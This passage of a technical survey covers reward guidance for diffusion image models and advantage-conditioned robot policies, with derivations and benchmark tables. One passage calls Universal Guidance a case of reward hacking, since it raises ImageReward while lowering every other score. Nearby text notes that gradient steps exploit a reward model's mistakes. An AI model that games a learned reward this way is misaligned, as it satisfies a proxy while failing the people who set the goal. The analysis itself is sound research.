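Part of the problem is that one-guess guidance is stronger than its nominal setting. An exact tilt with a constant of about 4.5 would reach the same mean reward of −0.19, with an even lower variance of 0.099, but its KL divergence would be only 4.36. One-guess guidance therefore moves farther from the base distribution than it needs to for the same reward.

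Pushing harder can also lower the reward. Doubling the constant to 2 moves the one-guess mean to 3.84 and lowers the mean reward from −0.19 to −0.72. The same change raises the exact tilt's mean reward to −0.56. A smaller constant doesn't fix the shortcut either. At 0.55, the variance matches the original exact tilt's, but the mean is 2.32 instead of 2.

### Damping the push

In this example, the exact guidance equals the one-guess guidance divided by $1+2\beta v_t$, where $v_t$ is the variance of the finished output given the current noisy one. Early in sampling, the output could still end up in many places, some of them close to the peak. The exponential gives those outcomes a lot of weight, so a gentle push is enough. A single guess contains no information about this spread, so the sampler pushes as if $v_t$ were zero.

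The correction follows directly. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant $\beta$ with a damped schedule,

$$\beta_t = \frac{\beta}{1+2\beta v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $\beta_t$ starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. Damping this way adds no computation, and it recovers the exact tilt if the base distribution is normal with the same variance in every direction and the reward is the quadratic one above. Images don't satisfy these conditions, so for images the user tunes $\sigma$.

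The obvious alternative, drawing more guesses, helps only slowly. The average of the exponentiated rewards depends mostly on the best guesses, and the best of $k$ normal draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations from the mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one guess to $k$ moves any output by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln k}$, if the starting noise stays the same. Doubling that limit means raising $k$ to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. The theorem doesn't give the error that remains after this correction, so typical outputs may improve faster than extreme ones. In their simulations with two groups of outputs, damping restored the lost variety better than eight guesses did, with an eighth of the computation.

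Real samplers also have an error in the opposite direction. The theory requires a noise schedule that becomes infinite at the start of sampling, so practitioners use other schedules, which leave the output partly dependent on the starting noise. Even with exact guidance, these schedules move the mean too little and leave too much variance. This offsets some of the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no such schedule gives the exact tilt.

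### Choosing between distant groups

Overshooting happens within one group of similar outputs. When the base distribution has several groups far apart, guidance based on a few guesses can instead raise the reward too little.

Suppose half the outputs cluster around −5 and half around 5, and every negative output receives a penalty of $R$. Exact tilting puts a share $1/(1+e^{-\beta R})$ of the outputs in the cluster around 5, which approaches 1 as the penalty grows. Guidance with any finite number of guesses leaves the share at one half, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero and so its gradient is zero at every guess.

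When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump on the right, the reward did provide some push, and one-guess guidance favoured the right-hand group. A more general problem is that once the noisy output has moved toward one group, nearly all guesses land in that group, so rewards elsewhere have almost no influence. Exact guidance does account for those rewards, because $h_t$ gives a rare ending exponentially more weight if its reward is high.

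*Best-of-n* selection avoids this problem by generating $n$ outputs independently and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the two-group example, the selected output is in the better group unless all $n$ outputs are in the worse one, so the probability of success is $1-2^{-n}$. In simulation, selection succeeded 50.2% of the time with one output, 74.0% with two, 93.1% with four and 99.6% with eight.

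Best-of-n also reweights the outputs. If ties have zero probability, it multiplies the density of a single attempt by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the percentile rank of the reward. This weight increases with the reward, so the covariance argument applies and the mean reward can't fall below that of a single attempt. But the number of attempts also determines how strongly best-of-n selects. If $\beta R = 1$, the exact tilt leaves 27% of the outputs in the worse group, while best-of-4 leaves 6%.

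Another test combined both problems. The base model generated points spread evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard, and the reward was a smooth bump centred on one spot. Dandapanthula and Boffi compared each method with the exact tilt for a constant of 10:

| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
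| One guess, best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| One guess, best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| One guess, damped, best of 4 | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here one guess gives too little reward and too much variety, the reverse of the normal example. Best-of-4 without damping overshoots, while best-of-2 without damping and best-of-4 with damping both come close to the exact tilt. These combinations would be hard to find with real images, because the exact tilt wouldn't be available for comparison.

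### Which rewards allow exact tilting

For some simple rewards, there is probably no efficient sampler that removes these errors altogether. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) study which quadratic rewards a sampler can tilt the base model's distribution by in a reasonable time, assuming it has the model's exact scores.

| Reward | Efficient sampler for every base distribution? |
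|---|---|
| Linear | Yes |
| Plus the squares of a few linear features | Yes |
| Plus the squares of many linear features | No |
| Minus the square of even one linear feature | No |

The negative answers rest on the standard conjecture that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in the class NP.

Linear rewards are easy because the score of the tilted distribution is the base score at a shifted point plus a constant vector. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the original image is scaled down by $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, then tilting by $e^{v\cdot x}$ gives

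$$\nabla \log p_\tau(x; v) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}} + \nabla\log p_\tau\!\left(x + \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}}\,v\right).$$

The sampler can evaluate this directly, with no guesses. Moitra and colleagues note that earlier work seems to have missed this simple result.

Tilting by a positive square reduces to the linear case because, for any number $y$, $e^{y^2/2}$ is the average of $e^{zy}$ over a standard normal $z$. The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. The sampler draws $z$ from the mixing distribution and then applies the linear tilt for that $z$. With several squares, it needs a separate $z$ for each, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of squares.

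For negative squares, the proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether some choice of plus and minus signs makes a list of whole numbers sum to zero. For 1, 2 and 3 the answer is yes, because $1+2-3=0$. The base distribution is uniform over all patterns of signs, and the reward is minus a large multiple of the squared sum. If any pattern gives zero, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on such patterns, so an efficient sampler would find one quickly.

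This is a worst-case result, and its proof requires exponentially large numbers in the reward. It doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the reward's scale, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. The earlier reward $-(x-a)^2$ is also a negative square, but tilting by it was easy because the base distribution was normal.

Under this result, tilting toward higher values of a linear reward is always easy. Requesting a particular target value is in the hard class when label errors are normally distributed, because it multiplies the density by the exponential of a negative square.

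A follow-up, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), gives an efficient sampler for any convex reward that depends on only a few linear features of the output and isn't too steep. The method bounds the reward from above with a mixture of linear tilts, samples from that mixture, and rejects some samples to correct the difference. The mixture has at most $(1+4LR)^k$ tilts, where $k$ is the number of features, $L$ the steepness and $R$ the range of the features. With $LR = 10$, the limit is 41 tilts for one feature, 1,681 for two and about 2.8 million for four. A neural reward model that scores a whole image is generally neither convex nor dependent on so few features.

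The same paper shows that concave rewards become tractable if the user instead penalises the Wasserstein distance from the base model, which measures how far outputs have to move. The sampler then draws an output $y$ from the base model and moves it to the point $x$ that maximises $r(x) - \lambda\|x-y\|^2$, rather than making good outputs more common.

But moving outputs can make them unrealistic. In the paper's illustration, the base distribution has two equal groups centred on −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is $-0.15(x-2)^2$. Tilting raises the mean reward from −1.27 to −0.26 by making the right-hand group more common. Moving the outputs raises the mean reward to −0.32 but shifts the left-hand group to 0, where the base model produces almost nothing. The choice of distance therefore affects both the outputs and how hard they are to compute.

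### Gradients that point away from the data

The direction of the push can also be wrong. Suppose all realistic outputs lie on a horizontal line, and the reward is the height above the line. Every realistic output has a reward of 0, so exact tilting changes nothing. But the gradient of the reward points straight up, so a sampler that adds it directly moves off the line.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analyse this failure in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*. They assume the data lie in a flat subspace, as Yuan and colleagues did for target rewards, and prove that, for one noise schedule, the raw gradient keeps the sample away from that subspace on average. The proof applies to the sample one unit of time before the end, when some noise remains, so their simulations are better evidence about finished outputs.

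Their correction takes the gradient through the model's prediction of the finished output:

$$G_t(x) = -b_t\,\nabla_x\Big(y - g\cdot\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x]\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $y$ a target value and $b_t$ a positive strength. If the data are normal and the reward is linear with normal label errors, the right $b_t$ makes this exactly the guidance for conditioning on the label $y$.

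The predicted output always lies in the data's subspace and depends only on the part of the noisy output within it. Moving the noisy output perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Guo and colleagues prove this for any data distribution in a flat subspace, provided the score is exact. Each step of the method needs one forward and one backward pass through the score network.

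The corrected method was tested with a learned score on data with 16 latent dimensions and 64 coordinates. The comparison method used the same residual to set the strength but pushed directly along $g$, and its outputs were much farther off the subspace.

Guo and colleagues also ask how high repeated guidance can raise the reward. In each round, their algorithm generates a batch, computes the gradient of the reward at the batch average, and uses that gradient to guide the next batch. They assume the reward $f$ is concave and smooth, with smoothness constant $L$. For a suitable choice of settings, the average output approaches the point in the subspace that maximises

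$$f(x) - \frac{c}{2}\,\|x-\bar\mu\|^2_{\bar\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data and $c$ is larger than $L$. The penalty is strongest in directions where the training data vary least. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the remaining gap in reward shrinks by a factor of $L/c$ per round.

For normal data, this point is also the peak of the tilted density with $\beta = 1/c$. In the earlier example, where the reward peaks at 3, $L$ is 2, so the theorem covers only tilts with $\beta$ below 0.5. The average output then stays below 1.5, which is halfway to the reward's peak. The proof covers only the average output, and it assumes a linear score network, which amounts to treating the data as normal.

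The algorithm can also retrain the diffusion model on its own outputs. The average output then approaches the unpenalised maximum within the subspace, with a gap of order $1/K$ after $K$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In the simulations, retraining reached this maximum, which guidance alone did not. But retraining also moved the samples outside the region of the training data and increased the error off the subspace.

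Staying close to the data's subspace doesn't guarantee that images look real. Guo and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward the same kind of artificial reward used in the earlier test that compared predicted and true reward. The reward rose over the rounds and then levelled off, reaching a higher value when guidance was stronger. As it rose, the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to increasingly abstract, stylised pictures.

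### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested their corrections on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward measured how blue an image was, undamped guidance produced flat blue pictures that lost the artist or the candles in the prompt, while damped guidance kept them. With ImageReward as the reward, undamped guidance omitted the brush requested for an archaeologist and showed a miner in a single scene instead of the requested split scene, and damping fixed both errors.

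These comparisons consist of four pictures per setting, without scores. The undamped runs used constants of 50 or 100, and the damped runs used 100. The damping setting $\sigma$ was between 0.05 and 0.15 for the ImageReward prompts. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the schedule would start at 33 instead of 100. The researchers also rescaled each gradient to unit length, which slightly weakens the guidance, so the constants don't have quite the same meaning as in the theory.

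They do report numbers for another reward, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and the reward was the log-odds that the model would answer yes when asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of a yes:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
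| One guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-guess guidance made the sign less readable, as scored by the same model that supplied the reward. Damping clearly improved on one-guess guidance, but its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error because each row comes from only 20 images. The eight-guess runs also used a constant of 50 instead of 100, so their advantage over one guess may come from the weaker push.

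Selection helped more than guidance. The better of two unguided images averaged 0.857, compared with 0.826 for a single image made with damped guidance. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds and a one-guess guided image took 11 to 23, so making two unguided images took only slightly longer than making one guided image. With 16 images to choose from, guidance made little difference.

### Looking ahead to finished images

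Several samplers from 2026 try to get better information about the finished image before they push. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called LiDAR that never computes the reward model's gradient. It works in three steps:

1. Generate a set of rough drafts for the prompt, typically 50 images made in about five denoising steps each.
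2. Score each draft with the reward model.
3. Run the full sampler, and at each step pull the noisy image toward high-scoring drafts and away from low-scoring ones. Drafts that the current noisy image could plausibly have come from count for more.

LiDAR samples its drafts from the model's full output distribution for the prompt rather than from the current noisy image. The sampler can therefore reuse them at every step, and a good draft can steer it even when the current image is far from that draft. With unlimited drafts of full quality, the method would give the exact $h_t$. Kim and colleagues set the constant to 5,000, so a difference of 0.01 in reward changes a draft's weight by a factor of $e^{50}$. The guidance then depends mostly on the highest-scoring drafts, so LiDAR resembles best-of-n selection on rough drafts followed by a careful redrawing.

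They compared it with Universal Guidance, which follows the gradient of the reward at the predicted average image, and DATE, which also adjusts the model's encoding of the prompt. In the earlier normal example, the guidance term from the predicted average is identical to one-guess guidance. All three methods used ImageReward as the reward. The other scores test whether the images improved in ways that the sampler didn't aim for. Besides the CLIP score, they are HPS, another learned model of human preferences, and GenEval, which uses object detectors to check for the requested objects, colours and positions. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps:

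| Method | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS | GenEval | Seconds for 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.355 | 58 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.267 | 0.438 | 33 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.478 | 13 |

Universal Guidance is a clear case of reward hacking, since it raises the score it optimizes but lowers every other score. LiDAR raises all four. On the larger model SDXL, Universal Guidance raised ImageReward only from 0.722 to 0.749 and slightly lowered the other three scores. LiDAR with drafts from a one-step model raised ImageReward to 1.006 and GenEval from 0.545 to 0.598.

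Kim and colleagues found that ImageReward correlates with the other scores across the drafts, which explains why choosing good drafts improves all the scores. The drafts are ordinary outputs of the base model, and the learned reward is a reasonable guide for such images. Gradient steps can move images away from these ordinary outputs and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Even three drafts of three steps each helped, raising ImageReward to 0.109 and GenEval to 0.439, and took about 5% more time.

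*How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents FMRG, a method that uses a *flow map*, a network trained to jump in one step from a noisy image to a later point in sampling. FMRG jumps to the finished image, scores it, and passes the gradient back through the network. It approximately maximizes the reward gained on a single path while limiting the total size of the push, rather than aiming at the tilted distribution.

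A more accurate look ahead doesn't prevent the loss of variety. In the example with a peak at 3 and a constant of 1, Huang and colleagues' formulas give a mean reward of −0.019 and a variance of 0.0019, compared with −0.19 and 0.135 when looking ahead with a single guess. The mean no longer passes the peak, but the outputs are almost identical to one another. They therefore stop guiding early and let the unguided model finish the image. For human-preference rewards, they guide for only the first quarter of the sampling time. This improved GenEval scores at every computing budget they tried, while guiding to the end produced visible artefacts.

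They also compared passing gradients back through the flow map with applying them directly. Applying them directly gave higher rewards but produced artefacts, as Guo and colleagues' analysis would predict. Passing the gradient back removes the part that points away from the data.

For the main test, the reward combined ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and another preference model called PickScore. All the results below use the same flow map based on FLUX.1:

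| Method | GenEval | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.668 | 8 |
| Best-of-n | 0.758 | 128 |
| FMRG | 0.770 | 20 |
| FMRG | 0.800 | 100 |

GenEval's object detectors weren't part of the reward, so the gain doesn't come only from exploiting the preference models. Best-of-n achieves about two thirds of the largest gain without using gradients, but it uses more compute than FMRG. FMRG with 100 evaluations raised the score for giving particular objects the right colours from 0.56 to 0.77, but raised the score for their positions only from 0.21 to 0.29.

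GenEval tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, not whether it looks natural or whether repeated samples differ. HPS is closer to a human opinion, but it is still a learned reward. None of the scores in these comparisons come from people rating the guided images.

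## Policies and robots conditioned on advantage

The gradient of a learned reward can steer a robot's actions as well as images, but many recent policies take an action's *advantage* as an input instead. The advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the behaviour policy. $V(s)$ is the average return when the behaviour policy chooses the first action too.

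### Why advantage contains less luck

A policy conditioned on a high return favours gambles that happened to pay off. Advantage mostly avoids this because $Q(s,a)$ averages over everything that could happen after the action. In the earlier example, the safe action returns 0.9 and the gamble returns 1 a tenth of the time. The behaviour policy's average return is 0.5, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.4, even in the runs where it paid off. Conditioning on a high advantage therefore selects the safe action.

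Subtracting $V(s)$ also helps. A high return may only mean that the run had reached a good position, while an advantage compares actions taken in the same position. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) trained similar policies on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, with either $Q$ or the advantage as the label. The policies conditioned on $Q$ succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, and those conditioned on advantage succeeded 47.2% of the time. Luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain this difference, because $Q$ is already an average over runs.

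The drawback is that the advantage has to be estimated, usually with a neural network, so these policies depend on a learned reward. Some luck can also remain in the estimate. A common method adds the actual rewards over the next few steps to the learned value of the state reached after them, which averages out only the luck that comes after those steps.

### Reweighting a policy by advantage

Frans and colleagues consider policies of the form

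$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the original policy and $f$ is never negative and never decreases. They prove that such a policy earns at least as much as the original. For a single choice, this is the covariance argument. To extend it to a whole run, let the new policy choose only the first action and the original policy choose the rest. The average return can't fall. Letting the new policy choose the second action as well can't lower it either, for the same reason, and so on to the end of the run.

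The theorem compares the new policy with the original. It doesn't guarantee that strong reweighting earns more than weak reweighting, even with exact advantages. Suppose the original policy goes left or right with equal probability. Going left always returns 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where the policy picks an action that returns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise one that returns 0. The original policy averages 0.45. Now multiply each action's probability by $Q$ raised to a power $w$:

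| Power $w$ | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 (original policy) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| Very large | 0.50 |

Any positive power makes the second choice perfect, so going right is now the better option. But $Q$ is still the expected return when the original policy makes the second choice, so strong reweighting makes the new policy avoid going right.

### Sampling the policy with guidance

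Frans and colleagues' method, CFGRL, uses classifier-free guidance to sample from a reweighted policy. It generates actions by *flow matching*, a method closely related to diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to a real action. Each recorded action gets the label 1 if its estimated advantage is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Guidance works as it does for images, with velocities in place of scores. In CFGRL's convention, a guidance weight of 0 gives behavioural cloning and a weight of 1 gives plain conditioning.

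With this yes-or-no label, the ideal policy at every positive weight is the original policy with the below-average actions removed. The weight has no effect because $f$ is 0 for actions with a negative advantage and 1 for the rest, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues still found that changing the weight could improve the results.

The likely reason is that guidance doesn't sample exactly from its target distribution, as the work on image models showed. In the toy example, suppose the action is drawn from a standard normal distribution and its advantage equals its value. The ideal policy keeps the positive half of the distribution, which has a median of 0.67. Solving the deterministic guidance equation at weight 3 gives a median of about 1.38. This sampling error raises the reward here because larger actions are always better. If the best action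 were only slightly above average, the same error would overshoot it.

### How much guidance helps in simulation

Frans and colleagues first compared ways of turning the same learned value function into a policy. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench collection, CFGRL averaged a 36.8% success rate. The best competitor, a diffusion policy trained with more weight on high-advantage actions, averaged 27.8%. On eight robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, the averages were 56.3% and 45.6%. Each result comes from only four training runs, which can differ widely. In one maze, CFGRL's success rate averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 43 points.

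That comparison doesn't include the unsteered policy, but a second set of experiments does. Here the task is to reach a given goal, and the label for each recorded action is a state that the run reached later. Bayes' rule multiplies the original policy by the probability that the action leads to the goal. That probability already acts as $Q$, so the method needs no learned value function. Some of the policies had two levels, one to choose intermediate goals and another to choose actions. The table gives average success rates in percent:

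| Tasks | No goal ($w=0$) | Plain conditioning ($w=1$) | Guidance ($w=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks with exact states | 2.7 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| 7 tasks with camera images | 2.3 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| The 17 state tasks, two-level policy | – | 27.9 | 40.6 |

Conditioning a policy on the goal helps, because without that information it rarely reaches the goal. Guidance adds another 5 to 13 points, but in one large maze it lowered the two-level policy's success rate from 75% to 57%.

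Success generally rose with the guidance weight, but on some tasks it fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think this happened because the policy had moved too far from the data. The best weight varies a lot between tasks. When Zhou and Levine tuned CFGRL, they chose weights of 2 or 3 on OGBench, but between 5 and 15 on OCBench, a newer benchmark whose data come from near-expert demonstrations.

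### Matching an advantage or maximising it

A yes-or-no label treats a slightly good action and an excellent one alike. A numerical label keeps the difference, but Zhou and Levine show that ordinary guidance then aims at the wrong distribution. Suppose the label $y$ equals the advantage plus a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the conditional score minus the unconditional one is

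$$-\nabla_a \frac{(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Multiplying this by $w$ and adding the unconditional score gives the score of the original policy reweighted by the factor

$$e^{-w\,(A(s,a)-y)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

As with a target reward, this is a bell curve centred on the target, so an action that beats the target by 1 gets the same penalty as one that falls short by 1. A higher weight increases both penalties.

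In the toy example with a label variance of 0.25, the reweighted policy has a mean of $4w/(1+4w)$ times the target. Raising the weight from $w = 1$, which is plain conditioning, to $w = 4$ moves the mean from 0.8 to 0.94 times the target and reduces the variance from 0.2 to 0.06. The mean never exceeds the target, whatever the weight. The deterministic sampler's mean is 1.12 times the target at a weight of 4, but it also approaches the target as the weight grows.

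Conditioning a policy on a very high advantage can fail because the training data may contain no actions with an advantage that high. On OCBench, the success of Zhou and Levine's own policies with plain conditioning dropped sharply at high advantage targets.

### Policies that ignore the advantage

A policy can't match a target advantage if the target doesn't affect its network's output. Zhou and Levine found that this was common when they used Kumar and colleagues' original method on 20 OGBench tasks. They compared the advantage they requested with the estimated advantage of the resulting actions. On the harder tasks, the estimated advantage was often about the same whatever the target.

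To find the cause, they computed the training gradient with the correct advantage labels and again with random ones. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1), so the labels had little influence on what the network learned. They also changed the target from the 10th to the 90th percentile of advantages in a state while holding the sampler's starting noise fixed. The resulting squared change in the action was less than half of that from drawing new noise at a fixed target.

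The policies' success rates were just as insensitive to the target. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters didn't fix the problem.

Zhou and Levine point out that the data usually contain only one action for each state. The network therefore never trains on both a good and a bad action for the same state, and it can do nearly as well in training by ignoring the label and imitating the recorded action. In that case the sampler reproduces the base distribution, even though the ideal conditional distribution has a higher mean reward.

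### Contrastive guidance

Zhou and Levine's method, Advantage Guidance, changes both sampling and training. For sampling, they use a high label $y_+$ and a low label $y_-$, and follow

$$u_0 + w\,(u_+ - u_-),$$

where $u_0$ is the score of the original policy, and $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the conditional scores for the two labels. They call this *contrastive guidance*. With normal label errors, each conditional score contains the gradient of a squared error. The $A^2$ terms cancel in the difference, leaving

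$$\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_a A(s,a).$$

This guidance always points toward a higher advantage and is the same as the guidance for the reward-tilted distribution with constant $\beta = w(y_+-y_-)/\sigma^2$. The policy no longer has a target to match, so it isn't penalised for exceeding one. The result holds for a broader class of label distributions, but only for clean actions, so applying the formula to noisy actions during sampling is an approximation.

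In the toy example, the approximation has a mild effect. The sampler still produces a tilted distribution with the full variance of 1, but with a label variance of 0.25 it shifts the mean by only 0.32 times the intended amount. The gap is much larger at the settings used in the experiments. On OGBench, Zhou and Levine used the labels 1 and −1 with a label standard deviation of 0.1, so a weight of 1 corresponds to a tilting constant of 200. With that constant, exact tilting would move the mean in the toy example by 200 standard deviations, but the sampler moves it by about 6.

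That calculation may also explain why the amount of label noise barely affected their results. For small errors, the sampler's shift depends only on the logarithm of the noise. Cutting the label standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the formula's constant a hundredfold but less than doubles the shift. The formula gives the right direction of guidance, but users still have to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

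### Training a policy to use the advantage

The two training changes make the policy respond more strongly to its advantage input. The first change is to train an unconditional network to imitate the recorded actions and a second network to add a correction based on the advantage. The second network then only has to learn how the advantage changes the action.

The second change, *action imagination*, provides several actions for each state. The unconditional policy generates seven actions in addition to the recorded one, and the learned value function estimates the advantage of each of the eight. Training standardises these advantages to have mean 0 and variance 1 in each state, adds a little noise, and uses the results as labels. Performance was worse with three extra actions, and using more than seven brought little further benefit.

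Both changes raised the sensitivity measures and the success rates, and combining them worked best. But action imagination relies more on the learned reward, because the value function must score actions that are not in the recorded data. If all eight actions are about equally good, standardising can also make small estimation errors look like real differences in quality.

Zhou and Levine tested the method on 20 tasks from OGBench, where the data come from scripted behaviour that pursues random goals, and six from OCBench. They trained every method ten times with the same value function. The table compares average success rates in percent. EDP trains the policy directly to produce actions with a high estimated $Q$.

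| Tasks | Plain advantage conditioning | CFGRL | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, one cube (5) | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| OGBench, two cubes (5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| OGBench, scene (5) | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| OGBench, puzzle (5) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| OCBench, one block (1) | 73.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| OCBench, two blocks (2) | 61.8 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
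| OCBench, chamber (3) | 46.3 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| All 26 tasks | 49.2 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 |

Advantage Guidance has the highest overall average, but it scores lower than EDP on the one-cube tasks and lower than both CFGRL and plain conditioning on the scene tasks. The five puzzle tasks account for about two thirds of its lead over plain conditioning.

To separate the effects of training and sampling, Zhou and Levine sampled the same trained policies with contrastive guidance, ordinary guidance and plain conditioning. They tuned the target for the last two. On OGBench, all three did about equally well, so most of the improvement there probably comes from a policy that responds to its input. On OCBench, contrastive guidance was clearly better. High targets there seem to lie outside the data, and contrastive guidance can use moderate labels instead.

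Best-of-n selection, which chooses the best of many unguided actions by their estimated $Q$, was again a strong alternative. It slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on OGBench but used much more computation. On OCBench, Advantage Guidance did better at every number of samples tested. Very strong guidance usually lowered success here too.

### Training robots on their own attempts

The largest test of advantage conditioning on physical robots comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, present a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Their training method, RECAP, first trains the model and a separate value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The researchers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations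 of one task and repeat a loop:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over to correct mistakes.
2. The researchers add the attempts to the data for that task and retrain the value function on all of them.
3. They use the value function to label each action as having a positive or negative advantage. Human corrections always count as positive.
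4. They retrain the policy on all the data, with the label as a short piece of text in its input. Each round starts again from the general pre-trained model, which helps prevent drift.

The robot then acts with the label set to positive.

The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. If an attempt is likely to succeed, a state's value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues estimate an advantage by comparing the value now with the value 50 steps later, about one second at the robot's control rate. Since the reward over those steps is −50, an action gets a positive advantage only if the robot comes more than 50 steps closer to finishing. A positive label can therefore reflect speed as well as success. Luck affects the label only if it occurs within those 50 steps.

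The policy usually runs with plain conditioning, a guidance weight of 1. Amin and colleagues found that high weights pushed actions toward the edge of what the model had learned and could make the robot's movements too aggressive. This fits the toy example, in which the same yes-or-no label pushed actions well past the ideal distribution. To select actions more strictly, they instead raise the advantage threshold for a positive label. They also add moderate guidance (weights of about 1.5 to 2.5) where it helps.

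They measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, on four main tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding more varied laundry, making a double espresso, and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared the final model with the same model before it had learned from its own attempts. Throughput more than doubled for varied laundry and espresso, and the failure rate fell by about half. The final success rate was at least about 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

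### What conditioning contributed

These gains combine several causes. Between the two measurements, the policy got new data from its own attempts, human corrections on some tasks, and new advantage labels. The experiments on two of the tasks help to separate them:

| | T-shirts and shorts | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts per round | 300 | 960 |
| Attempts with human corrections | None | 360 |
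| Throughput after two rounds | About 1.5 times the starting level | About twice the starting level |

Human corrections can't explain the gain on T-shirts and shorts, but they may explain some of the gain on boxes, where throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Every correction gets a positive label, so the policy can improve on boxes by imitating people.

In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. The starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

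Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of training the policy on the T-shirt and shorts task, using the same new data for each. *Advantage-weighted regression* imitates all the actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. *Proximal policy optimisation* directly makes high-advantage actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in each update. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy. Advantage-weighted regression produced a policy that succeeded reasonably often but was slow.

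This is the best evidence in the paper for conditioning itself, although both alternatives started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels. None of the comparisons included a policy that simply imitated the same new data, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the labels.

Fresh data can make a large difference. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained advantage-conditioned policies on three robot tasks, including folding laundry and assembling boxes. They compared offline training with training during deployment, where the policy was updated frequently on new attempts, and used the same number of gradient steps for both. Training during deployment raised the average success rate by 32.8 percentage points. Both versions condition on advantage, so conditioning alone can't explain that gain.

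### Holding the data fixed

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, include the comparison that the RECAP experiments lack. They trained policies to stack three bowls with one robot and to hang a key on a hook with another. Each task had 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and recovered. They tested each policy 30 times per task, from the same set of starting positions. All the policies in this table learned from the same 200 demonstrations:

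| Labels | How the label enters | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of RECAP | Text prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
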